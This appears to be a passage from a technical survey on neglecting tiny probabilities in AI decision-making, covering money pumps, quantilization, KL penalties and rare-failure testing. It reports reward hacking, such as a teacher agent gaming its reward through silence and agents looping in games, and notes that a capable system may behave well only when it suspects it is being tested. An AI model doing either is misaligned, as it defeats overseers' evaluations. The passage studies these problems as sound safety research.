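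Hayden Wilkinson goes further than Isaacs and defends fanaticism, the view that any chance, however tiny, of a sufficiently great good is better than a modest good for certain. Kosonen cites Wilkinson's proof that anyone who rejects fanaticism must give up either separability or stochastic dominance. Separability means that distant events an agent can't affect shouldn't change what it ought to do. Stochastic dominance means that an agent should prefer option X to option Y if X is at least as likely as Y to reach each level of value, and more likely to reach some level.

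### Versions of the rule and money pumps

Kosonen compares several exact versions of the rule. One version ignores unlikely states instead of unlikely outcomes. Suppose a machine draws a whole number from 1 to 100 and the agent ignores any state with a probability below 2%. It can choose between three gambles:

- X pays $1,000 on a 1 or a 2 and otherwise nothing.
- Y always pays $10.
- Z pays $1,000 on a 1 and otherwise $1.

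To compare X with Y, the agent needs only two states, "1 or 2" and "anything else". The first has a probability of 2%, so the agent takes it into account and prefers X, which is worth $20. When it compares Y with Z, the agent ignores the 1% chance of a 1 and prefers Y. To compare Z with X, it has to separate 1 from 2, because the gambles pay the same on a 1 but not on a 2. Each number has a probability of only 1%, so the agent ignores both and prefers Z, which pays $1 on anything else.

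The agent therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. If it considers only one trade at a time, a trader can charge it a small fee to swap X for Z, another to swap Z for Y, and a third to swap Y for X. The agent ends up with the gamble it started with and less money. Philosophers call such a sequence of trades a money pump, and many regard vulnerability to one as a sign that an agent's preferences are irrational.

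Two better versions avoid this cycle. Stochastic discounting replaces the most extreme gains and losses with the largest ones that still have a non-negligible cumulative probability, much like Armstrong's cap. Tail discounting cuts off both ends of the distribution and rescales the rest. But both break the Independence axiom of expected utility theory, which requires an agent that prefers one option to another to also prefer a chance of the first to the same chance of the second, if it otherwise gets the same third outcome.

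In Kosonen's example, a gamble G pays $1 half the time and otherwise loses $1,000,000. An agent that ignores probabilities below 2% would rather have nothing than G. But if the agent receives G with a probability of 2% and $1 otherwise, the probability of the big loss is only 1%, so under stochastic discounting the agent ignores it. The agent then values this package at $0.99, but at only $0.98 if G is replaced with nothing. It therefore prefers in advance to keep a gamble that it would reject if it came up.

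A trader can exploit this in two steps:

1. The trader offers to lock in the package for half a cent.
2. If the agent refuses and G comes up, the trader offers to swap G for nothing, free of charge.

The agent knows that it would accept the second offer, so refusing the first is worth $0.98. Paying half a cent leaves it with about $0.985, so it pays. Yet it could have kept the same package for free by refusing both offers. By paying, it also gives up its only chance to escape G, a gamble with a 50% chance of losing a million dollars. An agent that maximised expected value would refuse to pay, then get rid of G if it came up.

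In another money pump, an agent that neglects probabilities below some threshold will pay a substantial sum to raise the chance of a prize from just below the threshold to just above it, however small the increase. Kosonen considers this less troubling because the agent at least gets a slightly better chance of the prize for its money.

### Committing to a plan

An agent can escape the pump through resolute choice, the policy of sticking to plans it has already made. At the start it decides to refuse both offers, and it keeps G if G comes up. Kosonen argues that this is worse than losing half a cent, because the agent then holds a gamble that has a 50% chance of losing a million and can gain at most one dollar. The agent would follow the same plan however large the loss. The robot that drives into the flood has the same problem.

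Other responses to the money pump are no better. An agent that considers only the current offer avoids the original pump, but a reversed sequence of trades exploits it. A rule against paying for something the agent could keep for free stops the original pump, but in a three-way version the agent still pays twice as much as necessary. Kosonen concludes that money pumps greatly weaken the case for neglecting small probabilities. However, pumps that involve infinitely many outcomes can also exploit some agents that neglect no probabilities, namely those with unbounded utility.

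### Bounding utility

A designer can instead limit how good or bad any outcome can be, without changing the probabilities. A tiny chance of a promised reward then has little effect, because the reward's value can't exceed the limit. An agent that maximises expected utility with such a limit also satisfies Independence, so the trader can't exploit it. According to Kosonen, the standard axioms of expected utility theory require utility to be bounded.

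The drawback is that additional lives eventually count for almost nothing. Kosonen points out that a bounded agent would rather save some very large number of people for certain than take an almost certain chance of saving any greater number. For losses, the limit works like a fixed cap on C, which does no harm if it is well above any loss the robot could cause. Near the limit, however, a second catastrophe adds little to the measured loss.

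Tarsney argues that neither bounded utility nor tail discounting fully removes the influence of tiny probabilities, because most real choices involve small differences in probability rather than small probabilities. A vote, for example, slightly changes a chance of victory that was already substantial. Suppose a warehouse already has a 1% chance of burning down, and route B raises this to 1.0001%, an increase of one in a million. Tail discounting with a threshold of one in 100,000 still counts the added risk, because the fire is part of an outcome whose total probability is above the threshold. It would ignore the same added risk in a warehouse where only the robot could start a fire.

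An agent that refuses every trade of a sure gain for a tiny shift in probability would have to give up at least one of three principles. Tarsney lists them as having no cycles of preference, respecting a minimal form of dominance, and accepting that any outcome could be better or worse. Tarsney recommends a middle position, in which an agent can rationally have no preference either way in some of these cases.

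### Stochastic dominance with an uncertain background

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2019) offers a different reply, using stochastic dominance as the main rule of choice. On its own, this rule is very weak and doesn't settle the two-route example, because route B is more likely than route A both to return at least 1.01 and to return less than 1.00.

The result changes if the owner cares about a total that also includes other things, such as the profits of an unrelated business. Tarsney calls these other things the background payoff and assumes that they are independent of the choice. With enough uncertainty about the background payoff, the option with the higher expected value dominates the other. This needs more uncertainty when the difference in expected value depends on a smaller probability of a more extreme payoff. The principle can therefore require an agent to maximise expected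 value in ordinary choices while permitting it to refuse Pascal's mugger.

Suppose the background payoff has a symmetric distribution whose tails shrink by a factor of e for every b units. If C is a million, route A dominates route B once b exceeds about 10,000, which is B's extra gain of 0.01 divided by its chance of disaster. If C is 1,000, B dominates A once b exceeds about 280. If the chance of disaster were one in a billion and C were a billion, the expected loss would be the same as in the first case, but b would have to exceed about ten million for A to dominate.

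The drawback for safety is that the principle permits both routes when the background is less uncertain. If b is 1,000, A doesn't dominate B however large C is, so the owner may choose B even if the robot could burn down a town. Tarsney argues that anyone who cares about the total value in the world can't avoid great background uncertainty. For such a person, the principle would probably rule out B when C is a million, but a company that looks only at its own accounts might have too little uncertainty for the principle to do so.

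### Ignoring the outlandish instead of the improbable

Kaczmarek thinks that the size of a probability is the wrong test for whether to ignore it. In one of the paper's cases, a stranger asks for pocket change and promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In a second, a warlord also asks for pocket change and promises to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in a week's time. People tend to ignore the stranger but accept the warlord's offer, even if the two chances are equally small.

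Kaczmarek's explanation is that snow in Los Angeles fits what people already believe about the world, while the magic does not. An agent may ignore an outcome if it gives very little total credence to the models of the world under which that outcome can occur, but not just because the model it considers most likely rules the outcome out. For example, if someone has built a device that would destroy the world under one of two equally plausible theories of physics, they can't justify switching it on by assuming the other theory.

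This test separates the mugger's threats from the bit flips on the aeroplane, because cosmic radiation is part of accepted physics. It also handles repetition better, because if magic doesn't exist, a million strangers who promise it are no more likely to deliver it than one is. But the test doesn't protect against a danger that the designer's accepted models wrongly rule out.

### A screen for AI agents

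*Bounding the Long Tail*, a January 2026 preprint by Razdan, applies Smith's idea to AI agents. Razdan worries that anyone could control an agent that maximises expected utility by promising it an enormous reward, without having to deliver it. Razdan proposes that the agent discard every outcome with a probability below a threshold ε before deciding. A limit on utility and an estimate of how often offers are deceptive would give further protection.

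The threshold ε depends on the agent's own reliability. Let q be the probability that the agent's reasoning or perception is fundamentally wrong, for example because of a hardware fault or deception. Razdan suggests that q might be $10^{-10}$ or less in a well-designed system. If a hypothesis is less likely than q, apparent evidence for it is more likely to result from such a failure. The agent should therefore disregard the hypothesis and set ε no lower than q.

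This argument works well against a mugger, because a deceiver can produce the same evidence as an honest benefactor. It doesn't work for chance events in general. Suppose a machine draws one of a trillion numbers and the agent reads the result. Before the draw, that number had a probability of $10^{-12}$, well below q. But a random fault would hardly ever display that particular number, so the agent should still believe what it reads. The argument also fails for bit flips, because engineers estimate their frequency from known physics and don't need the agent to witness one.

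The threshold also works against safety, because a less reliable robot has a higher q and must therefore ignore more hazards. If q were one in 100,000, the robot would have to ignore the catastrophe on route B, while a more reliable robot would take it into account. Razdan notes that several independent agents deciding together could use a lower threshold, because a majority is much less likely to fail at once than a single agent. Identical copies of one program would gain little, since they would tend to share the same faults.

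The screen can also miss a catastrophe that the model divides into many outcomes. Razdan follows Smith in requiring that ε be no higher than the probability of the likeliest outcome. This ensures that at least one outcome remains, but on route B it could be the ordinary delivery. If the model divides the one-in-a-million catastrophe into 100,000 equally likely variants, each has a probability of $10^{-11}$, and a screen set at $10^{-10}$ removes them all. The screen would also ignore a risk just under $10^{-10}$ in each decision, even if a million copies of an agent each made 10,000 decisions. Over those ten billion decisions, the chance of disaster would be about 63%.

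In the preprint, Razdan leaves sequences of decisions to future work. Razdan responds to the worry about grave but improbable risks, such as a nuclear meltdown, by arguing that most catastrophic risks are far more likely than q, and that engineers can assess the rest separately with different thresholds. The first point is fair for route B if q really is $10^{-10}$. The second means the agent depends on someone else having found the rare hazards and built in protection against them.

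## How optimisation can make rare states likely

Training a new policy can change the risk of each run, while repeating runs with the same policy doesn't. A new policy may enter a state on every run even if the old one entered it only once in a million. This matters when a designer measures how rare a state is under a trusted policy, such as recorded human driving, and then trains an agent to earn more reward than that policy.

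Suppose a delivery robot receives a reward of 1 for each parcel it scans. In one loading bay, a reflective wall makes the scanner register the same parcel 50 times. A robot parked there also blocks a fire exit, which the owner regards as a loss of 1,000 but forgot to include in the reward. Human operators steering the robot park it there by accident once in a million runs. The expected loss is then 0.001 per run, and an evaluator that ignores states with a probability below one in 100,000 leaves the bay out. An agent trained to maximise scans parks there on every run, causing a loss of 1,000 each time. Jin and colleagues' criterion would have kept the bay in the evaluation, because it uses each state's probability under the policy most likely to reach it.

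Similar things have happened in practice. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that circled endlessly to hit the same boost instead of finishing the race.

### Sampling from the best fraction of a trusted policy

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method called quantilization to limit this effect. The agent starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as how often people choose each one. It ranks the actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the best one. With q = 1 it imitates people. As q approaches 0, it chooses the best action that people ever take.

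Let D(a) be the trusted probability of action a, and Q(a) the quantilizer's probability. The guarantee takes three steps:

1. The actions in the top fraction have a total trusted probability of q. To make their probabilities add up to one, the quantilizer divides each by q.
2. An action that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability is left, which is at most D(a)/q. Actions below the cut-off get zero. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action.
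3. Let E be any event, and Pr[E | a] its probability after action a. Then

$$\Pr\nolimits_Q[E]=\sum_a Q(a)\Pr[E\mid a]\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\Pr[E\mid a]=\frac{\Pr_D[E]}{q}$$

No event becomes more than 1/q times as likely. If q is 0.01, an event with a trusted probability of one in a million has a probability of at most one in 10,000.

The robot in the loading bay reaches this limit exactly if each "action" is a whole run, because every run that ends in the bay is in the top 1%. The average loss from the blocked exit rises from 0.001 to 0.1 per run, compared with 1,000 for the maximiser. If C were a million, the average loss would be 100 per run, and keeping it below 0.01 would require a trusted probability below one in ten billion.

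One worry is that an agent with a limited goal might build a maximiser to achieve it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) points out that a quantilizer avoids this if building a maximiser would be bizarre under the trusted distribution. If people would build one with probability one in a million, the quantilizer would do so with probability at most one in 10,000, the same limit as before.

In a related method, engineers draw N candidate actions from a model and take the one with the best predicted score. A given rare action is at most N times as likely to appear among the candidates as in a single draw, so N has the same role as 1/q. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies this method to robots whose neural networks turn images and instructions into movements. As N grows, the chosen action is more likely to be one whose score is overestimated.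 One proposed remedy is to spread the choice over several high-scoring candidates, so that a single wrong score can't determine the action.

### What quantilization assumes about hidden costs

The limit on probabilities holds whatever the rewards are, but a limit on losses needs further assumptions. Carey divides the agent's true performance into an explicit reward U, which the agent can see, and a hidden reward I, which it can't. If the hidden reward is never positive, and its average under the trusted distribution is at least −k, then

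$$\mathbb{E}_Q[U+I]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_Q[U]-\frac{k}{q}$$

The forum post *when to use quantilization* explains why no strategy has a better guarantee than the quantilizer. If a strategy is more than 1/q times as likely as people are to take some action, the entire hidden cost could lie in that action. Among strategies that stay within this 1/q limit, the quantilizer earns the most explicit reward because it gives the best actions as much probability as the limit allows.

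The guarantee can fail if the effects that U misses can be very good as well as very bad. Suppose one human run in 1,000 causes a loss of a million, another one in 1,000 prevents such a loss, and U reflects neither. The average hidden reward is zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could keep all the disasters and none of the rescues, for an average loss of 100,000 per run. Carey proves that if hidden rewards have no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

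Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. One was a pinball game in which a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers had better true performance than the maximisers on all three tasks. They clearly beat imitation on a task with a hopping robot, but did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The pinball data consisted of 380 human games, far too few to show how a quantilizer handles a one-in-a-million event.

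### Several decisions in a row

If an agent quantilizes each decision separately, the factors of 1/q multiply. Suppose a robot reaches the loading bay only by making an unusual turn at three junctions in a row, and people make each turn one time in 100, so they make all three once in a million runs. An agent with q = 0.01 can make each turn every time and so reach the bay on every run. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

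Quantilizing the whole series at once avoids the multiplication but gains little, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out over 10,000 similar and independent games. The best 1% of series beat the average by only about 0.03 standard deviations per game.

In an MDP, the designer can assign the hidden cost to states instead. Let $Z_\pi(s)$ be the share of time that policy π spends in state s, with later steps counting for less, and let σ be the trusted policy. Each state has an unknown penalty that is never negative, and the trusted policy incurs an average penalty of at most 1. In the worst case, the whole penalty falls on the state whose share of time has grown the most. An agent that prepares for this case maximises

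$$\sum_s Z_\pi(s)\,R(s)\;-\;\eta\,\max_s\frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)}$$

where R(s) is the explicit reward and η is the weight of the hidden penalty. The second term grows with the time the agent spends in the bay, whichever sequence of turns it used to get there, so splitting the journey into three steps no longer helps. If the trusted policy never visits a state, the ratio is infinite for any policy that does, and the agent stays away. Linear programming finds the best value efficiently, and the best policy doesn't need to remember earlier states, though it may have to choose at random.

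This version assumes that the designer knows the transition probabilities, and that the hidden penalty depends only on the current state and adds up over time. If states that are harmless separately cause harm in combination, the designer has to include the relevant history in the state.

### Penalties for diverging from a trusted policy

Developers of language models usually control optimisation with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

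$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\sigma)=\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\sigma(a)}$$

This is the logarithm of the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy π to its probability under the trusted policy σ, averaged over the actions π takes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If π always takes an action that σ takes with probability one in a million, the value is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats.

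A KL limit constrains only the average log-ratio between two policies' probabilities, so it is much weaker than a limit on how much more likely each action can become. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 diverges from its trusted distribution by at most 4.6 nats and makes a one-in-a-million event at most 100 times as likely. Another policy with the same divergence could cause that event on 38% of runs. Even a KL limit of 1 nat allows the event on almost 10% of runs.

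Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give a simple model of how this happens. A base model produces outputs x with probability π(x), and an automated judge gives each a score j(x). The policy with the best balance of score and KL penalty is

$$\pi_j(x)\;\propto\;\pi(x)\,e^{\beta j(x)}$$

where a higher β means a weaker penalty. Suppose one output in a million is bad, but the judge scores it 1 point above the good ones. With β at 20, the odds of a bad output rise by a factor of about 485 million, so 99.8% of the outputs are bad. If the correct score for a bad output is 1 point below a good one, the judge's mean squared error on the base model's outputs is only four in a million, so it looks almost perfect before training.

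Checking more of the base model's outputs hardly helps. Suppose there are 1,000 different bad outputs, and an expert label corrects the judge's score only for the output it covers. The theorem of Dandapanthula and colleagues implies that, with 99% confidence, about 90% or more of the optimised outputs would still be bad even after 1.6 billion labels on the base model's outputs. About 23,000 labels would be enough if they covered the outputs that optimisation might make common.

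Errors in the reward cause a different problem if they are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a policy can then earn arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the base model. Suppose an output with a probability of one in a trillion has a mistaken reward of a million. Producing it once in 1,000 runs adds 1,000 to the average reward but adds only about 0.02 nats to the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested seemed to have light-tailed errors, but they warn that future sources of reward may not.

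### When the trusted policy is a prediction

These calculations assume that the agent knows the trusted policy. In practice, the penalty usually measures the agent's divergence from a model trained to predict what people do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to such a predictor need not keep an agent close to the people it predicts. If people never take some action but the predictor gives it a small probability, the agent can take that action and incur only a small penalty, even though its divergence from the people themselves would be infinite.

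A careful Bayesian predictor has to leave room for such actions, because it can't be sure what people would do in a situation it has never seen. The predictor that Cohen and colleagues study considers every computable model of human behaviour and gives shorter programs a higher prior. Their theorem concerns an event E that has never happened before:

1. For each model of human behaviour, there is a twin that makes identical predictions until E happens and then switches to a policy with nearly the highest possible reward.
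2. The twin's program is longer by some number of bits Δ. It has to describe the reward function, the event E, one number related to the target reward, and a search for the policy. Its prior is therefore at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the original.
3. Until E happens, no data can favour the original over its twin, so the ratio between them stays the same.
4. When E happens, the predictor therefore gives the switch a probability of about $2^{-\Delta}$ or more. An agent that makes the switch pays at most about Δ bits of divergence for the rest of its life.

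If Δ is 20, the probability is about one in a million and the penalty is 13.9 nats, even if no human would ever make the switch. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, discussed earlier, relies on similar twins to make it careful, but here a false model of human behaviour allows the agent to act recklessly.

Giving the predictor more training data barely helps, because it affects the bound only by making simple events less likely to be new. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

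The theorem is about an ideal predictor that no computer can run, so the paper also tests part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. A second model rated how positive the student's replies were, and these ratings were the agent's reward. Mixtral was also the base policy, and a hard limit kept the agent's total divergence from it to at most 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

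With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned a neutral rating of 0.5. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few replies, after which silence was the expected continuation and used almost none. With 10 nats, the teacher fell silent only some of the time. A language model judge preferred the original teacher to the 20-nat version in 89% of comparisons, and to the 10-nat version in 85%.

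A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from real people than from the predictor. The experiment shows that an agent can enter an unlikely pattern and then stay in it, with most of the divergence coming from the entry. The teacher was silent for at least as large a share of longer conversations, so a low average divergence per word gives little reassurance. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theorem, because silence was a simple behaviour for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

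The proposed remedy is a pessimistic predictor, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. If one model gives "left" 0.7 and "right" 0.3, and another gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the predictor uses 0.7 and 0.2, and the agent asks a human for help with the remaining probability of 0.1. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, the predictor never gives an action a higher probability than people would, so limiting the agent's divergence from the predictor also limits its divergence from people. If people never do something, the agent never does it either. But nobody has found a practical way to compute such a predictor. Even with one, a divergence limit of 14 nats would let the agent regularly make a mistake that people actually make one time in a million.

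### Staying where the data are

When an agent learns from a fixed set of past data, as in MOReL, the designer can also keep it near familiar behaviour by setting a threshold on how often a state-action pair appears in the data. Suppose the data contain 10,000 runs with one decision each. The usual action returned 1.00 on average, while action X appeared in three runs and returned 1.05 each time. The treatments differ as follows.

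| Rule | Treatment of X | How often the new policy takes X |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the averages | Worth 1.05 | Every run |
| Density filter, at least 10 records | Worth 0 | Never |
| Copy the old policy below 10 records | No change | 3 runs in 10,000 |

The first rule assumes that nothing bad happens beyond what the three runs showed, while the other two assume that the agent shouldn't rely on an action with so little evidence.

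*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) introduced the density filter. The agent estimates what fraction of the data each state-action pair makes up, and gives any pair below a threshold b a value of 0. Earlier methods used only how often people chose an action in a given state. If a state appears once in the data, the action taken there has a frequency of 100% and passes that test, although one record is very little evidence. Liu and colleagues therefore count the state and the action together.

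With enough data, the new policy is provably nearly as good as the best policy that seldom leaves the well-covered pairs. The proof assumes that no value is below 0. If losses are possible, the designer has to use −C instead of 0, as with truncated MDPs.

The third rule, SPIBB, comes from *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017). The agent copies the old policy's probability for every state-action pair with fewer than N records and gives the remaining probability to the best of the other actions. If the old policy chose three actions with probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%, and only the last has too few records, the new policy keeps it at 1% and gives 99% to the better of the other two.

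With high probability, the new policy is then at most slightly worse than the old one. *More for Less* (2023) writes out the number of records this requires:

$$N=\frac{32\,V_{\max}^2}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2SA\,2^{S}}{f}$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a return, ε the permitted shortfall, γ the discount factor, A the number of actions and f the chance that the guarantee fails. With 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9, $V_{\max}$ = 10, ε = 1 and f = 1%, N is about 26 million. If a loss of a million is possible, $V_{\max}$ rises to a million and N becomes ten billion times larger. Experimenters therefore treat N as a setting to tune, which gives up most of the formal guarantee. Laroche and colleagues also tested a version in which the agent can lower the probability of rarely seen actions but not raise it. This version has no guarantee of safe improvement, but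 it was even safer in their experiments.

SPIBB needs to know the old policy. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which brings shielding to this setting, notes that the designer can estimate the old policy from the data instead. Liu and colleagues warn that such estimates are least reliable for rare states, where SPIBB depends on them most. In one of their small tests, SPIBB with an estimated policy at first got worse as the data grew, because rare events had begun to appear but there were still too few of them to judge reliably. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses known structure in the environment to reduce the data needed.

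Both thresholds protect against unfamiliar actions, but not against rare outcomes of familiar ones. Suppose the old policy took route B on 1% of a million runs. The data then contain 10,000 trips along it, enough to pass most practical thresholds, and there is a 99% chance that none ended in the catastrophe. Because the average return on these trips is 1.01, the new policy takes route B every time. The risk per run rises from one in 100 million to one in a million, the same hundredfold increase that a quantilizer with q = 0.01 allows.

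## Checking that the probability really is small

A probability threshold is useful only if the designer knows roughly how likely the excluded event is. The most direct way to estimate this probability is to run the agent many times and count its failures. When catastrophes are rare, the count is usually zero, and the designer has to work out how strongly that result supports a low probability.

### What a clean record shows

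Suppose a robot fails with probability p on every run, independently of its other runs. The chance that n runs are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. This chance falls to 5% when

$$p \;\approx\; \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, after n runs without a failure, the designer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because any higher rate would produce n clean runs in a row less than 5% of the time. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million clean runs. After only a million clean runs on route B, the risk could still be three in a million. If C is a million, that risk means an average loss of 3 per run, which is more than the 1.01 the route earns.

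The required number of runs grows in proportion to severity. To show that route B is better than route A, the designer has to establish that the chance of disaster is below about 0.01/C. That takes about 300,000 runs without a disaster if C is 1,000, and 300 million if C is a million. For 99.9% confidence instead of 95%, the 3 in the rule becomes 6.9.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a company that thinks one accident caused by its self-driving car would outweigh 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company has to show that the accident rate is below one per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, this takes 300 million miles without an accident.

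Measuring a small rate takes even more runs than bounding it. To estimate p with a typical relative error of e, the designer needs about $1/(pe^2)$ runs. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) calculates that measuring a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ to within 10% takes about 100 billion runs.

### When the rule of three fails

The rule assumes that the runs are independent and that the robot will later work under the same conditions with the same policy. Each assumption can easily be false.

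If the designer tests the robot in summer, a clean record provides little evidence about icy roads. A capable AI system could also behave differently in testing than in deployment. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that an intelligent system may deliberately avoid catastrophic behaviour when it suspects that it is in training. Its clean record would then be evidence only about situations that it suspects are training.

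When runs are not independent, a large test may give no more evidence than a small one. Suppose a fleet makes three million clean runs in 30 days, but the danger is a kind of storm that would wreck robots on any day it occurred. The designer has observed only 30 days without such a storm, and can conclude with 95% confidence only that such storms occur on fewer than about one day in ten.

When the policy changes, the count of test runs must start again, because the earlier runs came from a different agent. Repeated retraining also makes it more likely that some version will pass by luck. Suppose the designer retrains the robot after every failed test and tests each new version with n fresh runs. If every version has a failure rate of 3/n, each has a 5% chance of passing. After 20 versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one has passed. The designer should therefore take the failed tests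 into account or use a stricter test for each new version.

### Rare failures in training

A learning agent faces the same shortage of evidence. Like the self-driving car whose training runs contained no accidents, it may ignore a rare catastrophe just because it has never experienced one. This has the same effect as deliberately dropping the catastrophe, except that nobody chose the threshold, which depends on how long training lasted.

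This kind of neglect can occur even when failures are fairly common. *FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) studies an operator that runs small servers close to mobile users, such as self-driving cars. The operator moves each user's service between servers as the user travels, and can pay to keep a backup on another server. In one simulation with three servers, the server in use failed in 1% of time steps, and a failure without a usable backup cost 4,000. Going without backups therefore cost an average of 40 per step, while the delays in serving a user ranged from 2 to 10.

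Q-learning, the standard algorithm for such a problem, keeps an estimate of the long-run cost of every action in every state and adjusts it slightly after each step. With nine servers, the problem has 32,400 combinations of state and action. Even if the agent visited them all equally often, it would need more than three million steps to see an average of one failure in each. Meanwhile, it incurs a storage cost every time it keeps a backup. Siew and colleagues warn that the algorithm may learn to keep no backups because they don't seem worth the storage cost.

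In the three-server test, ordinary Q-learning produced a nearly random policy rather than one that consistently went without backups. The policy moved services too often and incurred large penalties when servers failed. This was still because training included too few failures for the algorithm to learn how to handle them.

Siew and colleagues correct this with importance sampling, which means sampling rare events more often and then giving each one less weight. Their agent learns in a simulator that raises the failure rate from its true value $\epsilon$ to a higher value $\hat\epsilon$. The agent multiplies what it learns from each step by

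$$w=\begin{cases}\epsilon/\hat\epsilon & \text{if the server fails}\\[2pt] (1-\epsilon)/(1-\hat\epsilon) & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the simulator raises the failure rate from 1% to 50%. Each failure then has a weight of 0.02, and each ordinary step a weight of 1.98. The average cost of failures is 0.5 × 0.02 × 4,000 = 40 per step, the same as before, but the agent encounters a failure on about half its steps instead of about one in a hundred.

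The simulator sets $\hat\epsilon$ according to the share of the total value that comes from failures, so $\hat\epsilon$ depends on how severe they are. Under the same rule, an agent training on route B would see the catastrophe in about one simulated run in 1,000 if C is 1,000, and in about half of all runs if C is a million.

Siew and colleagues prove that their basic algorithm converges on the best policy. In their simulations, it kept backups and had higher storage costs, but its average cost was lower than that of ordinary Q-learning. However, the weights depend on the true failure rate, so the designer has to know it already. If servers actually fail ten times as often as the designer believes, the agent will learn the best policy for the wrong failure rate.

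### Estimating an unknown failure rate

Importance sampling can also estimate an unknown failure rate if the designer knows how often the possible causes occur. Suppose a robot crashes if and only if a gust, a wet patch and a sensor fault coincide. Each occurs independently on 1% of runs, so the crash rate is one in a million. The designer knows the three frequencies but not that the combination is dangerous.

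The designer raises each frequency to 50% in a simulator. All three conditions then occur together in about one run in eight, and each such run has a weight of $(0.01/0.5)^3$, or 8 in a million. A thousand simulated runs contain about 125 crashes, so the estimated crash rate is 125 × 0.000008 / 1,000, which is one in a million. This estimate is typically off by about 8%, and ordinary testing would need about 140 million runs to be as accurate.

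In general, the designer draws N runs $x_1,\dots,x_N$ from an altered distribution Q instead of the true distribution P, and calculates

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[x_i\text{ is a failure}]$$

where the last factor is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. This estimate is correct on average if Q can produce every failure that P can. The ideal Q would produce nothing but failures, in proportion to their true probabilities, but finding it would require knowing all the failures in advance.

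A poor choice of Q can produce a misleading estimate. For example, if the robot also crashes in fog and the simulator hardly ever produces fog, nearly every set of runs will give too low an estimate. Corso and colleagues note that a search may also concentrate on a single kind of failure and miss the others. One safeguard they describe is to use several altered distributions together with the original one, which limits how unreliable the estimate can become.

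### Searching for failures that random testing missed

In 2018, Uesato and colleagues showed that random testing could miss failures even when the test was as long as the training. One of their agents controlled a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. After fewer than 300,000 training runs, a typical version of the agent fell about once in 110,000 runs. A random test would have needed more than 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall.

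Their alternative was to learn where the failures were likely to be:

1. They recorded the starting conditions and outcomes of runs during training, when the agent was weaker and failed more often.
2. They trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training.
3. They drew many possible starting conditions at random, picked the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and ran the finished agent from there. They repeated this until it failed.

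The table gives the median results for five agents of each kind.

| Task | Runs to find a failure at random | Runs with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a simulated car without hitting a wall | 1,000 | 5 |
| Keeping a humanoid standing | 110,000 | 33 |

For the humanoid, the search took about 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Random testing took 77 hours on average.

Finding a failure doesn't show how common failures are. To estimate the rate, Uesato and colleagues used the predictor to choose difficult starting conditions more often, then reweighted the results. For the humanoid, getting within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence took 15,000 runs instead of 510,000. They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. In random testing, 36 versions never failed, so those results couldn't be used to rank them. Selecting by the guided estimates gave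 a version more than three times as reliable as a random choice among those 36.

The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the finished agent's failures. If training creates a new kind of failure, it won't show up in the earlier agents' records. A simpler method, replaying the exact conditions that had caused failures in training, didn't always work, because an agent can learn to handle those conditions and still fail in others.

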